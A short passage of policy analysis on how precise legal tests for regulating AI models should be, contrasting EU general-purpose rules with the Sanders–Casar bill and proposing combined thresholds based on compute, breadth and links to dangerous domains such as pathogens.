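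A legal test needs to be more precise when mistakes have worse consequences. Under the EU rules, a company that wrongly classes its speech program as general-purpose does some unnecessary paperwork and can argue for an exception, so the Commission can accept a vague definition. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a mistake about whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence might send someone to prison, so the same vagueness would be much harder to justify.

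Combining the tests would avoid some of these mistakes. Regulators could use breadth and compute to decide which chatbot developers must test their models, then base restrictions on the results. Narrow programs would need different triggers, such as a link to pathogens, medical treatment or public benefits. A chess engine would need no assessment unless someone connected it to something dangerous. Regulators would have more work than under a single threshold, especially in biology, where they would have to judge which abilities are dangerous without publishing instructions for using them.
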